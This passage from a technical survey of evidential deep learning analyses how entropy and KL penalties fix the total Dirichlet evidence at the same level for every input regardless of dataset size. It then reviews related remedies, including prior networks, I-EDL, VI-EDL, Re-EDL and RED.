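The most common remedy for the collapse is an *entropy penalty*, a term that raises the loss when the predicted distribution is narrow. The expected cross-entropy then has its minimum at a finite width instead of at zero. The exact formula for this minimum depends on the true class probabilities and the weight of the penalty, but not on the number of training examples. A network that reaches the minimum therefore outputs the same amount of evidence however many examples it has seen.

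### A penalty that is also a prior

The differential entropy h(Q) of a second-order distribution Q is highest when Q is flat. The penalised loss for one input with label y subtracts a multiple of it:

$$\mathbb{E}_{p\sim Q}[-\ln p_y]-\lambda\,h(Q).$$

The *penalty weight* λ is a positive number that the designer chooses. Many papers write the penalty as a KL divergence from the flat Dirichlet, Dir(1, …, 1), which comes to the same thing. The flat density has the value (K − 1)! everywhere, so

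$$\mathrm{KL}\big(Q\,\|\,\mathrm{Dir}(1,\dots,1)\big)=\int Q(p)\ln\frac{Q(p)}{(K-1)!}\,dp=-h(Q)-\ln\,(K-1)!\,.$$

The last term does not depend on the network. It is 0 for two classes and 12.8 for ten.

The penalty can stop the distribution from collapsing to a point mass because, as S grows, the penalty's gradient shrinks more slowly than that of the expected cross-entropy. When S is large, the entropy of a Dirichlet falls roughly as $-\frac{K-1}{2}\ln S$. Raising S by 1 therefore adds about $\lambda\frac{K-1}{2S}$ to the penalty and reduces the expected cross-entropy by about $\frac{K-1}{2S^2}$. The two amounts are equal at S = 1/λ, so narrowing the distribution lowers the total loss until S reaches that value and then raises it.

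The penalised loss also has a Bayesian interpretation. *A General Framework for Updating Belief Distributions* (Bissiri, Holmes and Walker, 2013) asks how someone should revise a belief when they have a loss function but no trusted model of how the data arise. Given a prior Q₀ and a loss ℓ, the answer is to choose the Q that minimises

$$w\,\mathbb{E}_{Q}[\ell]+\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,Q_0),\qquad\text{which gives}\qquad Q\propto e^{-w\ell}\,Q_0 .$$

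With the log loss and w = 1, the factor $e^{-\ell}$ is $p_y$, and the update is Bayes' rule. Dividing the objective by w turns it into the penalised loss with λ = 1/w. The KL divergence is special here because it makes the updates coherent, meaning that taking in the observations one at a time gives the same belief as taking them in all at once. *Principles of Bayesian Inference using General Divergence Criteria* (2018) stresses that w has to be calibrated against the prior, or the result loses its meaning as a probability distribution.

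Evidential training uses this formula but accumulates evidence differently. In Bayesian updating, the belief after the first observation becomes the prior for the second. The evidential loss instead adds a penalty for every training example, always relative to the same flat prior. Bengs and colleagues point out that the prior's influence therefore does not fade as the dataset grows, whereas it would fade in ordinary Bayesian learning.

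### The exact optimum

Shen, Ryu and colleagues worked out what the penalised loss leads to in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?* (2024). The derivation takes only a few lines. If labels at x follow the label distribution η, the average penalised loss is

$$\sum_k\eta_k\,\mathbb{E}_Q[-\ln p_k]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_Q[\ln Q(p)]
=\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_Q\!\left[\ln\frac{Q(p)}{\prod_k p_k^{\eta_k/\lambda}}\right].$$

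The product in the denominator is the density of a Dirichlet with parameters $1+\eta_k/\lambda$, apart from its normalising constant. The whole expression therefore equals

$$\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(Q\,\|\,\mathrm{Dir}(1+\eta/\lambda)\big)+\text{constant}.$$

A KL divergence is zero only when its two distributions coincide, so the unique optimum is

$$Q^*=\mathrm{Dir}\!\left(1+\frac{\eta(x)}{\lambda}\right),\qquad S=K+\frac1\lambda .$$

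The optimum over all second-order distributions is a Dirichlet, even though the argument doesn't assume that Q is one. Replacing the flat prior with Dir(α₀) changes the optimum to Dir(α₀ + η/λ). As λ approaches zero, the optimum narrows to a point mass at η, the same collapse that the unpenalised loss produces.

Shen and colleagues' Theorem 5.1 assumes unlimited data and a network flexible enough to reach the optimum at every input. With finite data, the observed label frequencies replace η. For a coin that landed heads in a fraction f of its tosses, the optimum is Dir(1 + f/λ, 1 + (1 − f)/λ). For a photograph whose label the network has memorised, the labelled class has a concentration parameter of 1 + 1/λ and every other class has 1. The total concentration is K + 1/λ in all these cases.

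### Three losses with one optimum

Several well-known methods turn out to minimise this same loss, although their inventors motivated them differently.

*Being Bayesian about Categorical Probability* (Joo, Chung and Seo, 2020) proposes *belief matching*, which puts a Dirichlet prior on the class probabilities at each input and trains the network to match the posterior given the label. Its loss is the expected cross-entropy plus λ times the KL divergence from the prior. Charpentier and colleagues train their posterior networks with the expected cross-entropy minus λ times the entropy of the predicted Dirichlet, and justify this loss through the general framework for updating beliefs. With a flat prior, the two losses differ only by the constant λ ln (K − 1)!.

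Prior networks look less similar. Malinin and Gales prescribed a target for each label, a Dirichlet with 1 + ν for the labelled class and 1 for the rest, where ν is a large number such as 100 or 1,000. In a revised version from 2019, the loss is the KL divergence from the network's output Q to this target, known as the reverse KL. Written out, it is

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(Q\,\|\,\mathrm{Dir}(1+\nu e_y)\big)=\nu\,\mathbb{E}_Q[-\ln p_y]-h(Q)+\text{constant},$$

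where $e_y$ is the vector with a 1 for class y and 0 elsewhere. Dividing by ν gives the penalised expected cross-entropy with λ = 1/ν. Setting a target evidence of 100 is therefore the same as setting a penalty weight of 0.01. Prior networks also have a second loss term, which asks for a flat Dirichlet on examples of unfamiliar inputs, so the equivalence covers only the familiar ones.

The original prior networks used the forward KL, which reverses the order of the arguments, and this makes a large difference for ambiguous inputs. Take a fair coin and ν = 10, so that the targets are Dir(11, 1) for heads and Dir(1, 11) for tails. The reverse KL averages the parameters of the targets, so its optimum is Dir(6, 6), which has a single peak at 1/2. Minimising the forward KL fits one Dirichlet to cover both targets. The best fit is about Dir(0.42, 0.42), which concentrates probability near 0 and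 1 and is even more spread out than the flat distribution. Shen and colleagues note that the forward KL can lower accuracy and needs an extra loss term to classify well.

The expected squared error behaves similarly but has no Dirichlet as its exact optimum. With the same penalty, the best second-order distribution is a bell curve around η, cut off at the edges of the triangle of class probabilities. Its width depends on λ and again not on the number of examples. (The penalty that Sensoy and colleagues actually used in 2018 removes the evidence for the labelled class first, which changes the result.)

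### What λ stands for

Under Bayes' rule, each observed label adds 1 to the Dirichlet parameter for its class. The optimum Dir(1 + η/λ) is therefore the posterior from a flat prior after seeing 1/λ labels at x, in exactly the true proportions η. The penalty weight λ fixes this number of labels in advance, and it is the same for every input. Liu and colleagues likewise describe 1/λ as the strength of the evidence that one label supplies.

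The table shows the optimum for a fair coin at four values of λ, and the effect on a ten-class prediction when the label is certain.

| λ | Assumed observations, 1/λ | Optimum for a fair coin | Standard deviation of P(heads) | Probability of a certain label, ten classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | (1.5, 1.5) | 0.25 | 0.18 |
| 0.1 | 10 | (6, 6) | 0.14 | 0.55 |
| 0.01 | 100 | (51, 51) | 0.05 | 0.92 |
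| 0.0001 | 10,000 | (5001, 5001) | 0.005 | 0.999 |

At λ = 0.1, the network's optimal prediction is Dir(6, 6), even after a million tosses split equally between heads and tails. This is the Bayesian posterior for five heads in ten tosses. Bengs and colleagues warn against interpreting such a distribution as ignorance about the coin, since predicting a broad distribution can minimise the loss even when the network has learned the bias exactly.

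The last column shows a side effect on the prediction. The mean of the optimum is

$$\hat p_k=\frac{\lambda+\eta_k}{1+\lambda K},$$

which lies between the true probability and an even split. With ten classes, a certain label and λ = 0.1, the parameters are 11 for the correct class and 1 for each of the others, so the correct class gets 11/20 = 0.55. The distortion grows with the number of classes: with 1,000 classes, even λ = 0.001 leaves a certain label with a probability of only 0.50. The classes keep their order, so the classifier still picks the right one, but its probabilities are far too cautious. *Being Bayesian about Categorical Probability* presents this smoothing as an advantage, because it follows from Bayes' rule instead of an arbitrary adjustment. That defence depends on the assumed number of observations being reasonable.

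The penalty also distorts the estimate of aleatoric uncertainty. The usual measure, the mean entropy of the class probabilities, should be zero when the label is certain. In the ten-class example it is 1.49 at λ = 0.1 and 0.43 at λ = 0.01, out of a maximum of 2.30. Shen and colleagues object that a quantity meant to describe randomness in the data should not depend on a training setting.

At the optimum, vacuity equals K/(K + 1/λ) for every input in the training distribution, whether the image is a clear 0 or a digit that could be a 0 or a 6, and whether that kind of image is common or rare. If vacuity varies among familiar inputs in a trained network, the variation comes from how the network falls short of the optimum.

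### Could λ depend on the amount of data?

Since 1/λ plays the role of a count, an obvious idea is to set it to the real count. For a single coin tossed N times, this works perfectly. With λ = 1/N, the optimum is

$$\mathrm{Dir}\big(1+Nf,\;1+N(1-f)\big),$$

which is the exact Bayesian posterior. The N penalties, each with weight 1/N, add up to a single prior for the whole dataset.

The method fails even with two coins. Suppose the dataset contains 1,000 tosses of one coin and ten of another, half the tosses of each coin landed heads, and the network's input identifies which coin was tossed. Setting λ = 1/1,010 gives both coins a total concentration of 1,012. This is about right for the first coin, whose Bayesian posterior has a total concentration of 1,002, but the second coin's should be 12. The network's standard deviation for the second coin's probability of heads would be 0.016, when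 the correct value is 0.14.

For coins, this is easy to fix by applying the penalty once per coin instead of once per toss, which gives each coin its own posterior. This does not work for photographs, because hardly any two are identical. Applying one full-strength penalty per photograph means setting λ = 1, which treats every other image in the dataset as irrelevant to this one. With ten classes, a label that is certain then gets a probability of 0.18. At the other extreme, λ = 1/N treats all N labels as if they belonged to this one photograph.

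The appropriate count lies between 1 and N and varies by input. It depends on how informative the labels of other images are about this one, which depends on how the network generalises. A Bayesian neural network places one prior on the weights, so the effective count at each input follows from the data and the model. The evidential loss has only λ and no count for each input, which posterior networks try to supply through their density estimate.

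Liu and colleagues suggest that the network can learn the count, because its evidence output varies with the input. This is doubtful, because although the network can output a different total for each x, at the exact optimum the total is the same for every x. Liu and colleagues accept that evidential uncertainty does not go to zero as the data grow, and argue that it measures the spread in the class probabilities for fixed network weights, not uncertainty about the weights.

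Bengs and colleagues consider making λ a decreasing function of N, but find this unsatisfactory too. The uncertainty would then fall as it should, but only because someone had chosen the rate outside the learning process.

### Two requirements and a disputed proof

Bengs and colleagues label their two minimum requirements A1 (the expected uncertainty never rises as N grows and falls at least once) and A2 (convergence to a point mass at η). Both apply to the second-order distribution with the lowest total loss on the N labels. They argued that the penalised loss fails whether λ is large or small. For large λ, their Theorem 2 compares a point mass at η with a distribution spread over a small region around it. The spread raises the expected loss slightly, but it also raises the entropy, which lowers the penalised loss by more if λ is large enough. The optimum is then not a point mass even with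 unlimited data, which violates A2.

Theorem 3 concerns small values of λ. By Jensen's inequality, any spread raises the expected loss. If λ is so small that the entropy reward never offsets this increase, the optimum is a point mass for every N. Its uncertainty is zero from the start and cannot fall, which violates A1. Bengs and colleagues acknowledged that their two ranges of λ might leave a gap where neither theorem applies.

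Shen and colleagues found an error in both proofs, which take the entropy of a point mass to be 0. That is correct for a variable with finitely many values, such as a die that always shows six, but the class probabilities p vary continuously, so the proofs need differential entropy. A uniform distribution over an interval of width w has differential entropy ln w, which is 0 for w = 1, −4.6 for w = 0.01, and goes to minus infinity as the interval shrinks to a point.

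With the correct value, a point mass incurs an infinite penalty at any λ above zero, so it can never be the optimum, and Theorem 3 is false. The theorem would still be false if the continuous range were approximated by a grid, on which a point mass does have entropy 0. Moving a small share δ of the probability to another cell raises the expected loss in proportion to δ, but raises the entropy by about δ ln(1/δ). The ratio of the entropy gain to the loss increase grows without limit as δ shrinks, so a small enough δ always lowers the penalised loss.

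The conclusion of Theorem 2 holds in a stronger form. As the data grow, the optimum approaches Dir(1 + η/λ), which is not a point mass for any fixed λ above zero, so A2 fails for every such λ. Shen and colleagues also show that the result holds without any of the smoothness conditions that Bengs and colleagues imposed.

A1 fails too, though not for the reason given in Theorem 3. Vacuity stays at K/(K + 1/λ) for every N, and other uncertainty scores can rise with N. For a fair coin and λ = 0.1, the observed frequency after one toss is 0 or 1, and the optimum is Dir(11, 1) or Dir(1, 11), with a differential entropy of −1.49 and a standard deviation of 0.08. After many tosses the optimum approaches Dir(6, 6), with an entropy of −0.56 and a standard deviation of 0.14. The forecaster therefore becomes less certain of the coin's bias as evidence accumulates. Bengs and colleagues were right that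 the penalised loss meets neither requirement, although one of their two proofs cannot be repaired.

### What the simulation computed

Bengs and colleagues also ran their coin simulation, which used the squared error, with the penalised loss. The table gives their average entropies for a fair coin, computed on a grid of 1,000 cells, where the maximum is 9.97 bits.

| λ | N = 10 | N = 100 | N = 1,000 | N = 10,000 | N = 100,000 |
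|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7.38 | 6.53 | 4.87 | 3.44 | 1.58 |
| 1 | 9.62 | 8.19 | 6.43 | 4.94 | 3.22 |
| 10 | 9.96 | 9.68 | 8.19 | 6.53 | 4.87 |

The entropy falls steadily along each row of the table, dropping from 9.96 to 4.87 at λ = 10. The three-class version of the simulation shows the same decline. At first sight this contradicts the theory, because N should make almost no difference if every toss has its own penalty.

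The likely explanation is that the program counted the penalty once for the whole dataset. The entries depend almost entirely on the ratio of N to λ. For example, 6.53 appears both at λ = 0.1 with 100 tosses and at λ = 10 with 10,000. For the squared error and a single penalty, the optimum is approximately a bell curve around the observed frequency with variance λ/(2N). On a grid of 1,000 cells, its entropy is 6.53 bits at λ = 0.1 and N = 100, 8.19 at λ = 1 and N = 100, and 4.87 at λ = 0.1 and N = 1,000, matching the table. With one penalty per toss, N would cancel out, and the entropy would stay near 9.7 for λ = 0.1 and near 9.97 for λ = 10.

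At λ = 0.00001, Bengs and colleagues report an entropy of zero for all sample sizes. This does not fit the other results, because the ratio at N = 10 is the same as in the top right cell of the table, where the entropy is 1.58. The bell curve is narrower than a grid cell at that point, so the grid or the numerical search may have caused the mismatch.

Bengs and colleagues took the high entropies at large λ as support for their theorems, because the optimum was still far from a point mass after 100,000 tosses. But the entropy falls by about 1.66 bits for each tenfold increase in N, so the width shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, as it does for a Bayesian posterior. The simulated distributions are converging to a point mass, but from a wider start. The loss in the theorems, which is also the one that networks minimise, has one penalty per example. The simulation therefore provides little evidence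 about that loss, and the case against it rests on the exact optimum.

They also noticed that a coin with a 5% chance of heads gave nearly the same entropies as the fair coin, and concluded that λ controls the uncertainty regardless of the data source. The squared error probably explains much of this similarity. Its bell curve has the same width whatever the coin's bias, whereas a Bayesian posterior would be less than half as wide for the 5% coin as for the fair one.

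### The penalty as a heuristic

Practitioners still use the entropy penalty, including some who know about these results. The click model of Ramirez Milian and Oosterhuis is a recent example. It treats the probability that a user clicks on a search result as the product of two factors, the chance that the user looks at that position on the page and the chance that the result appeals to them. Only the clicks are observable, and a click rate of 0.2 could come from factors of 0.5 and 0.4 or from 0.8 and 0.25, so a single best estimate can be misleading. The model therefore predicts a Beta distribution (a two-class Dirichlet) for each factor.

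The theorems about expected losses do not directly cover this model, because it maximises the average likelihood of all the clicks together. Ramirez Milian and Oosterhuis give a separate argument that, in theory, its training also leads to point masses. They present the entropy penalty, combined with early stopping, as a common heuristic that yields a useful proxy for uncertainty, not as a way to obtain the correct distribution.

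The penalty has a better rationale here than in ordinary classification. If several combinations of factors explain the clicks almost equally well, it encourages the model to spread probability over all of them. Spreading worsens the fit more when only one combination explains the clicks well. Because the likelihood covers all the clicks jointly, the penalty does not grow with each click. For a single coin scored this way, with λ below 1 and many tosses, the variance of the best distribution is approximately λ/(1 − λ) times that of the Bayesian posterior. This variance shrinks with more tosses, although λ still determines its scale.

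Ramirez Milian and Oosterhuis tested the model on two public collections of search queries with simulated clicks, so they knew the true factors. Their main experiments used no entropy penalty. With their best training method, the distributions for the position factors ended up around the true values. With a less stable method, confidence rose to extreme levels and the distributions gave almost no probability to the true values.

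In a separate experiment, Ramirez Milian and Oosterhuis varied λ. Values up to 0.001 made the model less confident about the appeal of the results but had no meaningful effect on how well it predicted clicks. At λ = 0.25, its predictions became considerably worse, and the distributions for the position factors were too wide to be informative. Predictive performance could therefore be used to rule out a very strong penalty, but not to choose between a weak one and none, even though the reported confidence differed. The researchers judged the widths for the position factors by eye, since they know of no objective way to evaluate them.

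## What do the other remedies hold in check?

Under an entropy penalty, the exact optimum gives every familiar input the same total evidence. Other remedies restrict only the evidence for wrong classes, or cap what the output layer can produce. Still others give the network information that labels lack, either examples of unfamiliar inputs or an estimate of how dense the training data are around an input. Most of these remedies limit the evidence through another number that the designer chooses. Only the density estimate takes the size of the dataset into account, and the rest of the training can undo its effect.

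### The penalty of 2018

Sensoy and colleagues wanted the total evidence to shrink to zero for any example that the network cannot classify correctly. They imagine a network in which a large circular stroke produces evidence for the digit 0, but some sixes contain the same stroke. If those sixes are rare, weakening the link between the stroke and the 0 would raise the total loss, so the network keeps producing misleading evidence for 0 on those sixes.

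Their penalty is a KL divergence from the flat Dirichlet, but they first remove the evidence for the labelled class:

$$\lambda_t\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\mathrm{Dir}(\tilde\alpha)\,\|\,\mathrm{Dir}(1,\dots,1)\big),\qquad \tilde\alpha_y=1,\quad \tilde\alpha_k=\alpha_k\ \text{for}\ k\neq y .$$

If the image with α = (28, 1, 1) belongs to the first class, its modified parameters are (1, 1, 1) and the penalty is zero. If it belongs to the second class, they are (28, 1, 1) and the penalty is 4.11. The penalty's weight in epoch t is $\lambda_t=\min(1,t/10)$, so it reaches full strength after ten passes through the data. Sensoy and colleagues increase it gradually because a strong early penalty could push misclassified examples to the flat distribution before the network has had time to learn them.

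This penalty does not stop the collapse for an input whose label is certain. With two classes and α = (a, 1), the expected cross-entropy is 1/a and the penalty is zero for every a, so the optimum is still at infinite evidence. The same holds for a label that the network has memorised.

Ambiguous inputs have the opposite problem. For α = (a, b), a label in the first class adds a penalty of ln b − 1 + 1/b, and a label in the second class adds ln a − 1 + 1/a. Evidence for either class is therefore costly whenever the other label turns up. For a fair coin, α = (c, c) and λ = 1 give an average loss of

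$$\psi(2c)-\psi(c)+\ln c-1+\frac1c ,$$

which is lowest at c ≈ 1.33. The vacuity is then 0.75, even after a million tosses, while a coin that nobody has tossed has a vacuity of 1. With the squared error, which Sensoy and colleagues actually used, the optimum is about (1.12, 1.12) and the vacuity 0.89. A thoroughly studied coin ends up looking almost like an unknown one.

The table gives the optimum for coins with different biases, using the expected cross-entropy, λ = 1 and unlimited tosses.

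| Chance of the more common side | Optimal α | Vacuity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | (1.33, 1.33) | 0.75 |
| 0.9 | (5.2, 1) | 0.32 |
| 0.99 | (50.2, 1) | 0.04 |
| 1 | (∞, 1) | 0 |

The epistemic uncertainty should be zero in every row, because the tosses have revealed each coin's bias completely. A full entropy penalty with λ = 1 would at least give the same vacuity, 0.67, in every row. Under the 2018 penalty, the vacuity depends on how random the coin is, so it measures aleatoric uncertainty even though it is labelled epistemic. If the rarer side has a small probability ε, the optimal S is roughly 1/(2ε) and the vacuity is roughly 4ε.

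Shen and colleagues' theoretical analysis simplifies the 2018 loss by using the full KL divergence, which includes the evidence for the labelled class. Their optimum has a finite width everywhere, so it does not describe the original classifier, whose evidence is unlimited for clear inputs. Their broader point, that the number of examples cancels out of the optimum, holds for both versions.

### Uncertainty that follows the errors

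Trained networks show a similar coupling. Davies, Cerutti and colleagues (2023), in *Knowledge from Uncertainty in Evidential Deep Learning*, trained 90 small networks on handwritten digits with the 2018 penalty. For each digit, they compared average uncertainty with *recall*, the share of that digit's test images classified correctly. The correlation was −0.9975, where −1 means that all points lie on a downward-sloping straight line. The rank correlation was weaker, at −0.85, so a few digits with unusually poor recall may account for part of the near-perfect linear correlation.

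They then used simple classifiers to predict each test item's class from its uncertainty score alone. For film reviews, the classifiers correctly predicted whether a review was positive or negative 94% of the time, as often as the original language model did. For digits, they were right 38% of the time, compared with about 10% for guessing. If the score measured ignorance about individual reviews, it would be unlikely to separate positive from negative ones so well. Davies and colleagues argue that the network makes more mistakes on one class than on the other, and that the penalty turns this into a difference in evidence.

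They trained with the log loss of the mean, which makes the coin example more extreme. For a fair coin, that loss cannot fall below ln 2, and the penalty cannot fall below zero. Dir(1, 1) is the only Dirichlet that reaches both limits, so total ignorance minimises the regularised loss at every sample size.

The experiment does not isolate the effect of the penalty, however. Davies and colleagues compared their networks with prior networks, for which the correlation was −0.40, and with EDL-GEN, an evidential classifier that generates its own unfamiliar images for training, for which it was −0.49. But EDL-GEN also penalises evidence for wrong classes, so the penalty alone cannot explain the difference. Training on unfamiliar examples seems to weaken the coupling even where a similar penalty remains.

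### Limiting the evidence for the labelled class

If the trouble with clear inputs is that nothing restrains the evidence for the labelled class, one can add something that does. Deng, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainty Estimation by Fisher Information-based Evidential Deep Learning*, use the *Fisher information matrix*, which measures how much a draw from a distribution reveals about the distribution's parameters. For a Dirichlet it is

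$$\mathcal I(\alpha)=\mathrm{diag}\big(\psi'(\alpha_1),\dots,\psi'(\alpha_K)\big)-\psi'(S)\,\mathbf 1\mathbf 1^{\top},$$

where ψ′ is the derivative of the digamma function, roughly 1/x for large x, and **1** is a column of ones. A class with a lot of evidence carries little information in this sense. Their method, I-EDL, changes the 2018 loss in two ways.

Fisher information-based evidential deep learning multiplies each class's share of the expected squared error by $\psi'(\alpha_k)$. For α = (28, 1, 1), the weights are 0.036 for the first class and 1.64 for the others, so an error on the first class counts about 45 times less. Deng and colleagues give the example of a handwritten 4 that looks like a 9. The image is labelled only as a 4, so the ordinary squared error penalises all evidence for the 9. With the new weights, the network can keep more of the evidence it has already assigned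 to a class.

I-EDL also subtracts $\lambda_1\ln\det\mathcal I(\alpha)$ from the loss, which does limit the evidence. At α = (a, 1), this term adds about $2\lambda_1\ln a$ to the loss as a grows, while the fit improves only by order 1/a². The two balance at a finite point, about (16, 1) for λ₁ = 0.01, whereas the 2018 loss would produce infinite evidence. The limit again comes from a weight and does not depend on how many examples the network has seen. The 2018 penalty also stays in the loss, so evidence for both sides of a fair coin is still penalised.

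Deng and colleagues tested the two changes separately on a task with five classes and only five labelled photographs of each. They measured how well the total evidence separated these classes from photographs of birds, where 100 is a perfect score. The 2018 loss scored 76.5. Adding only the determinant term, which limits the evidence, raised this to 79.7, adding only the weights raised it to 81.8, and adding both raised it to 82.5. Most of the gain therefore came from the weights. Shen and colleagues ran I-EDL on larger image collections and did not find its performance outstanding.

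In *Variational Inference for Evidential Deep Learning*, Tang, Jia and colleagues (2026) argue that the 2018 penalty leaves evidence for the labelled class unrestrained, so a network can lower its loss simply by making its features and weights larger. They argue that such a network produces very large amounts of evidence even for random noise. Their method, VI-EDL, returns to the full KL divergence from the flat Dirichlet and combines it with the expected squared error. The optimum of this loss, which the previous section covered, has a finite width that depends on the penalty weight.

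The new part is the last layer. VI-EDL learns one *prototype*, a typical feature vector $r_k$, for each class, and computes the evidence from the angle between the prototype and the input's features $\hat x$:

$$e_k=\mathrm{softplus}\big(\gamma\,(\cos(\hat x,r_k)-m)\big).$$

The softplus function, ln(1 + eˣ), is a smooth version of the ReLU. Since a cosine never exceeds 1, no class can receive more evidence than softplus(γ(1 − m)), which is about 16 when γ = 20 and m = 0.2. Lengthening the feature vector no longer increases the evidence, because the cosine doesn't depend on length. But training adjusts γ and m along with the rest of the network, so the cap can rise, and the KL term has to stop it from rising too far.

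### A weaker prior and no penalty

Chen, Gao and Xu object to the 2018 penalty for almost the opposite reason. In *Revisiting Essential and Nonessential Settings of Evidential Deep Learning* (2024), they point out that it pushes the evidence for every wrong class towards zero on all training examples, including those classified correctly. A badly written 3 may well resemble an 8, so some evidence for the 8 is reasonable. They measured the effect on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The table gives the average evidence per test image and the score for detecting unfamiliar images, where higher is better.

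| Classifier | Penalty | Correct class | Other classes | Unfamiliar images | Accuracy | Detection score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 classifier | yes | 283 | 1.7 | 29 | 88.5% | 82.3 |
| 2018 classifier | no | 1,123 | 49 | 471 | 90.2% | 84.5 |
| Re-EDL | yes | 70 | 0.6 | 9.5 | 90.1% | 83.7 |
| Re-EDL | no | 830 | 32 | 302 | 90.1% | 85.5 |

The penalty cuts the evidence for the correct class to a quarter in the 2018 classifier, although it does not apply to that class directly. Chen and colleagues explain that the loss depends on probabilities. When the other classes have almost no evidence, moderate evidence for the correct class is enough to make it very probable.

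The detection score is lower with the penalty, even though the penalty puts familiar and unfamiliar images further apart on average. Unfamiliar images get about 10% as much evidence as familiar ones with the penalty, compared with about 40% without it. The detection score depends on how far the scores of individual images overlap, which the averages do not show. Chen and colleagues also found cases where the penalty helps, notably when the test images are noisy, and they suggest that it restrains the network much as a general limit on its weights would.

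Re-EDL, their own method, drops the penalty and makes two further changes, both of which they had introduced in an earlier version called R-EDL. One concerns the prior. The usual rule $\alpha_k=e_k+1$ gives the prior a total weight equal to the number of classes. Suppose a network with 100 classes finds 100 units of evidence for one class and none for the rest. It then gives that class a probability of only 101/200, or about 0.5. Re-EDL replaces the 1 with an adjustable constant c, so that

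$$\alpha_k=e_k+c,\qquad u=\frac{cK}{S}.$$

With c = 0.1, the same evidence gives a probability of 0.91. Liu and colleagues regard this as a natural extension in Bayesian terms, since the prior's weight should reflect how strongly one believes the prior before seeing evidence. They cite a proposal from subjective logic to fix the total weight at 2, which here would give c = 0.02 and a probability of 0.98.

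Tang and colleagues disagree on theoretical grounds. They derive an upper bound on their classifier's error on new data and prove that c = 1 minimises it. However, their framework allows only values of 1 or more, so the proof does not show that 1 is better than the smaller constants that a many-class problem seems to need. The value that minimises the upper bound also may not minimise the error itself.

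The other change removes the variance term from the expected squared error, leaving

$$\sum_k (y_k-\hat p_k)^2 .$$

Chen and colleagues object that the variance term always pushes the evidence up and so drives the Dirichlet towards a point mass. They are right about that term, but removing it does not make the evidence finite. For α = (c + e, c) and a label in the first class, the remaining loss is 2c²/(2c + e)², which still approaches zero only as e goes to infinity. For ambiguous inputs, this loss does not determine the total evidence, and neither do the other plug-in losses that Hayta and colleagues analyse.

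So the loss cannot be what makes Re-EDL's scores useful. Chen and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by experiment. They took an ordinary classifier with an ordinary loss and replaced only the softmax with

$$\hat p_k=\frac{\mathrm{softplus}(z_k)+c}{\sum_j\big(\mathrm{softplus}(z_j)+c\big)} .$$

This change alone improved the detection of unfamiliar images by more than 4%. Shifting every logit by the same amount leaves a softmax's output unchanged but alters the new layer's output, because the constant c makes up a large share of the total when the logits are weak. In this account, the benefit comes from the form of the output layer, not from second-order training.

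### Examples that stop teaching the network

A network can also have too little evidence to learn from. Pandey, Choi and Yu (2025), in *Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models*, prove that a training example with zero evidence for every class contributes nothing to learning, whatever its label. The gradient that reaches a logit $z_k$ is a product,

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_k}=\frac{\partial L}{\partial \alpha_k}\cdot\frac{\partial e_k}{\partial z_k},$$

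and the second factor vanishes at zero evidence for all the usual output layers. With a ReLU it is exactly 0 for any negative logit. With a softplus it equals $1-e^{-e_k}$, and with an exponential it equals the evidence itself, so at an evidence of 0.01 both are about 0.01. The example can begin to count again only if updates from other examples happen to move it out of this region.

The problem can greatly reduce accuracy. Pandey and colleagues report about 36% accuracy for a ReLU network trained with the evidential squared error on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, which they say is nearly 40% below an ordinary softmax classifier. The 2018 penalty worsens the problem because it is meant to push misclassified examples towards zero evidence. That is probably also why Sensoy and colleagues had to phase it in.

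The remedy, first introduced in 2023 as RED, adds a term that rewards evidence for the correct class, which provides a gradient where the ordinary one vanishes. The generalised version covers a family of output layers. Pandey and colleagues present this as a fix for the training process and do not address how to interpret the resulting uncertainty. In Liu and colleagues' Bayesian reading, the extra term gives each observation more weight. It further increases the evidence, without any reason for the total to match the amount of data.

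### Training on unfamiliar inputs

These methods compute the training loss only on familiar inputs, so the evidence for unfamiliar inputs depends on how the network extrapolates. Prior networks address this by training on familiar and unfamiliar examples together. The familiar examples use the sharp targets of evidence ν from the previous section, and the unfamiliar ones use the flat Dirichlet. A weight γ determines how much the unfamiliar set counts.

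With the reverse KL, the optimum is again a Dirichlet whose parameters are a weighted average of the targets' parameters. Let p(x) be the density of familiar examples at x and q(x) the density of the unfamiliar ones that the designer has supplied. Then

$$\alpha(x)=1+\nu\,r(x)\,\eta(x),\qquad r(x)=\frac{p(x)}{p(x)+\gamma\,q(x)} .$$

For γ = 1 and two sets of equal size, r(x) is the probability that an example found at x belongs to the familiar set, so the total evidence is ν times the output of a classifier that separates familiar from unfamiliar inputs. Unlike the plain entropy penalty, this remedy pushes the evidence down on unfamiliar inputs. But the number of training examples still does not enter the formula, and the result depends on which unfamiliar examples the designer picked. Where neither set has any examples, the loss does not determine r(x), and the network extrapolates as before.

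The forward KL of the original networks spreads the Dirichlet over the targets for every label an input can have, as the fair coin in the previous section showed. It does this because the loss becomes very large wherever a target has probability and the network's Dirichlet has almost none, a property Deng and colleagues call "zero-avoiding". The reverse KL instead penalises the network for placing probability where a target has almost none.

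The stretching distorts the prediction itself when one label is more common than the other. Suppose the first of two classes occurs 90% of the time and ν = 100. The reverse KL gives Dir(91, 11), which predicts 0.89 for the first class. The forward KL gives about Dir(0.61, 0.19), which predicts only 0.77 and has most of its density near 0 and 1. Raising ν does not fix this, because it moves the target peaks further into their corners. Going from ν = 10 to ν = 100 raises the forward prediction only from 0.76 to 0.77.

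Deng and colleagues reprint CIFAR-10 accuracies from Charpentier and colleagues' posterior network experiments, which used random noise as the unfamiliar set. The forward KL version reached 27.5%, the reverse KL version 64.8%, and a posterior network 84.9%. The reverse KL helped a great deal but evidently did not remove every difficulty.

Published results for the reverse version differ widely, and Shen and colleagues traced much of this to the network's architecture. They trained reverse prior networks on CIFAR-10, with CIFAR-100 as the unfamiliar set, using two standard image networks, VGG-16 and ResNet, each with and without *batch normalisation*. This common layer rescales a unit's outputs by their mean and spread within the current batch of examples. Removing it improved the detection of unfamiliar images, though Shen and colleagues do not establish why. Familiar and unfamiliar images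 probably produce different means and spreads, so the rescaling may erase part of the difference that the network is supposed to learn.

Their loss also fluctuated heavily during training, which they attribute to a conflict between the two sets. The formula for r(x) suggests how such a conflict could arise. With their weight of γ = 5, an image equally common in both sets would get only a sixth of the evidence ν. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain similar small photographs, yet the network has to separate them sharply.

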